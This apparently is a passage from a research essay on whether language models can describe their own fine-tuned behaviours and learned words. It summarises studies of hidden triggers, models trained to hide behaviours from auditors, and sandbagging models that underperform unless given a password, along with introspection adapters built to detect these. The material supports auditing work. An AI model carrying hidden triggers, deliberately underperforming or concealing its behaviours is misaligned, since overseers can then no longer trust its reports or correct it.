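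Wang and colleagues found that bigger adapters can also end up using mostly one direction. They trained an adapter on one layer that could have used 64 directions, then compared its additions when the model read a training example with those when the model read a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost exactly the same line. For a model trained on safe choices, the words closest to that direction included *lowering*, *cautious* and *reductions*, and also *clarinet*.

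Bozoukov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the vectors for risk and for insecure code. The two should have something in common if fine-tuning switched on a general ability to describe oneself. After everything the risk vector shared with the code vector was removed, between 92 and 100 percent of the model's answers about risk were still correct. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. A simpler interpretation is that one vector represents risk and the other represents bad code, and that the model could already talk about both.

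A correct report also seems to require that the model has learned the behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* followed a model as it learned to switch to French whenever a certain marker appeared. Early in training, when the marker had little effect, the model reported this behaviour correctly on at most 8 percent of questions. Once the marker mostly worked, the figure rose above 50 percent. The researchers had to train a separate reporting adapter at each stage, but the training data were the same throughout, so the adapters weren't just repeating the data.

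### Triggers that models can't name

Hidden triggers are much harder for models to report. Betley and colleagues trained some models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then asked them whether their behaviour depended on such a trigger. When Wang and colleagues repeated this on Gemma, the models followed the trigger almost perfectly but were worse than the untrained model at reporting it. The models in the original experiment were better at reporting it, so the result may depend on the model or the training.

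Naming the trigger for a trained behaviour is harder still. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave thousands of models a favourite topic that appeared only when triggered by a three-digit code, then trained an adapter to report the code. The adapter got 0 out of 100 right on each of five base models, about the same as random guessing.

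They suggest that the task resembles running a program backwards. To reveal a hidden topic, a model only has to start producing it, but to name the code, it has to find an input that its own detector would accept. They admit this is speculative, but if it's right, learned words avoid the problem because the word is itself the trigger and the researcher puts it in the question.

### Training a model to describe what changed

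Models' unprompted reports are patchy, so several groups have trained models to report their own behaviour. The usual method is to fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then train one shared adapter that makes every copy state its own behaviour. Researchers can then attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the model what it learned.

Goel and colleagues trained an adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 others. A judge rated the reported topics from 1 to 5. On a small Qwen model, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model without it. Another adapter, which learned to recover a headline from models trained on news stories, scored 4.22. Neither adapter could do the other's task, scoring 1.22 and 1.25.

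In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and eight much more varied kinds of behaviour. They also added a round of training that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which other researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent using the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so both figures are higher than they would be with a single guess.

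The adapter's main weakness is false reports. In one test, it was applied to two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform. With the adapter, they reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of answers, but models that don't sandbag also did so in 15.8 percent. Many of the correct reports had wrong details, such as a password that unlocks good performance, because the sandbagging models used to train the adapter had passwords. Shenoy and colleagues say the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set when a model has none of them. Trained translators of soft prompts risk making the same error.

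In a harsher outside test, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* compared the shared adapter with one trained separately for each model on that model's own data.

| | Shared adapter | Separate adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report in five tries | 39% | 66% |
| All answers that name a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

The shared adapter scored perfectly on a model that inserts French phrases and zero on one that switches to French entirely. When it failed, it nearly always confidently named a different behaviour. Human raters found a smaller difference in false reports than the automatic judge did, though in the same direction. The separate adapter also has an unfair advantage, because anyone who has the training data could read it.

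In all these cases, somebody chose the behaviour in advance. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic case. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for ordinary purposes, and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. Adapters trained to report these side effects worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. This is closer to the problem of a concept that nobody has labelled, although the researchers still had to measure each change before they could train a model to report it.

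### Access, or a shift in both at once

A correct report has at least two possible explanations. The model may be able to consult some record of its own tendencies. Or training may shift the model's behaviour and its self-description together, without the model needing to consult such a record. For example, if fine-tuning pushes a model towards the idea of risk, it will pick risky lotteries and will also say "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety.

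*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models have access to their own internal states. The argument has some force, because the question put to the model contains no clue to its training, so the answer must come from inside the model. But every answer that relies on training also comes from inside the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use sentiment analysis as an example. A model that labels a review as positive is reading its internal state, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. They want evidence that a model represents facts *about* its own states, and they doubt that accuracy alone can ever provide it.

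The results with steering vectors favour the combined shift. A vector that applies the same push to every input contains no record of past choices, yet it produces both the behaviour and the report. Wang and colleagues propose that the model already has an internal representation of the concept, which many of its other abilities use, and that training simply activates this representation. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter worked tolerably well even when they reduced it to a single vector, but they don't claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense.

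The best evidence that models have access to what they learned comes from training them on intricate behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for several attributes, and the models then reported those weights accurately. A general push towards one concept couldn't produce a list of arbitrary numbers. Singh and colleagues agree that the experiment has strong controls, but note that the model may be recalling stored knowledge about itself rather than observing its decisions as it makes them. Stored knowledge would be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model learned.

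Comparisons between models give a less clear picture. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets this against a study of grammar, in which models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, and calls the evidence mixed. Several more recent results are negative:

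- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored models' predictions about themselves against measured behaviour. The predictions fitted the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25, so they were mostly about models in general.
- *The Quine Test* (2026) compared descriptions that a model wrote from a record of its own choices with descriptions that another model wrote from the same kind of record. They predicted the model's behaviour about equally well, with scores of 0.852 and 0.846. A description that the model wrote without any record did better, at 0.904.
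- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their writing is. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, the reports followed the style of the text. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

The temperature result resembles what may have happened with ~flattery, where Gemma could have described its tone from the compliments it had just written.

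A good way to separate the explanations is to look for cases where a model's behaviour doesn't match its description of that behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report one in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on incorrect trivia answers, which made the models harmful in many other ways, and then on correct answers to undo this. They measured how harmful the models were, and how harmful the models said they were, on scales from 0 to 1.

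| Average for the three sizes | After incorrect answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Across all the models, the two measures correlate at 0.79, which the researchers take as evidence of self-awareness. But the second round of training repaired the models' self-assessments much more than their behaviour, especially in the smaller models. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers, but the gap still fits neither explanation well. A model with good access to its own behaviour would have reported that it was still harmful, and a single shared cause should have moved both scores by similar amounts. Perhaps training on correct answers mainly restored the usual chatbot's description of itself. So a model's report that it has recovered deserves less trust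 than its earlier report that it was harmful.

An easier test would be to ask the fine-tuned model about someone else. If a model trained on risky lotteries also says that its user, the average investor and a rival chatbot all prefer risk, training has changed its idea of how anyone chooses, but if only its answers about itself change, it has learned something about itself.

### What carries over to learned words

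Gemma could explain ~wrong as a word with a meaning, without introspection, so the dispute over introspection matters less here. It can explain what a rude answer is without any information about whether its own answers are rude. To explain ~wrong in the same way, it only needs the trained row to activate a concept that it can also describe. Wang and colleagues propose this mechanism for fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues suggest a similar one for soft prompts.

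Models don't always report their trained behaviour. Gemma never mentioned that ~like made it overuse "like". Training may have made the token *like* more probable directly, without involving any concept of filler words. The fine-tuning experiments are unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, because most of them use behaviours with an obvious name, such as risk-taking. It's also unclear whether Gemma would have done better if asked "Do you overuse a filler word?", the sort of narrow question that fine-tuned models usually get.

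As with the combined shift, Gemma may describe ~wrong responses as incomplete and incoherent just because the word is in the prompt. One could test this by keeping ~wrong in the prompt but asking Gemma to describe *formal* responses. If Gemma says those also lack complete and meaningful answers, the original description wasn't really about ~wrong.

The experiment with unknown cities suggests a stricter test. The prompt would offer ~wrong and ~flattery as lettered options and ask which one means praising the user. A second run would swap the two words' embedding rows and ask again. Each prompt contains both vectors, so any general influence they have on Gemma's writing should stay roughly the same. If Gemma associates each meaning with its own word, its answer should change.
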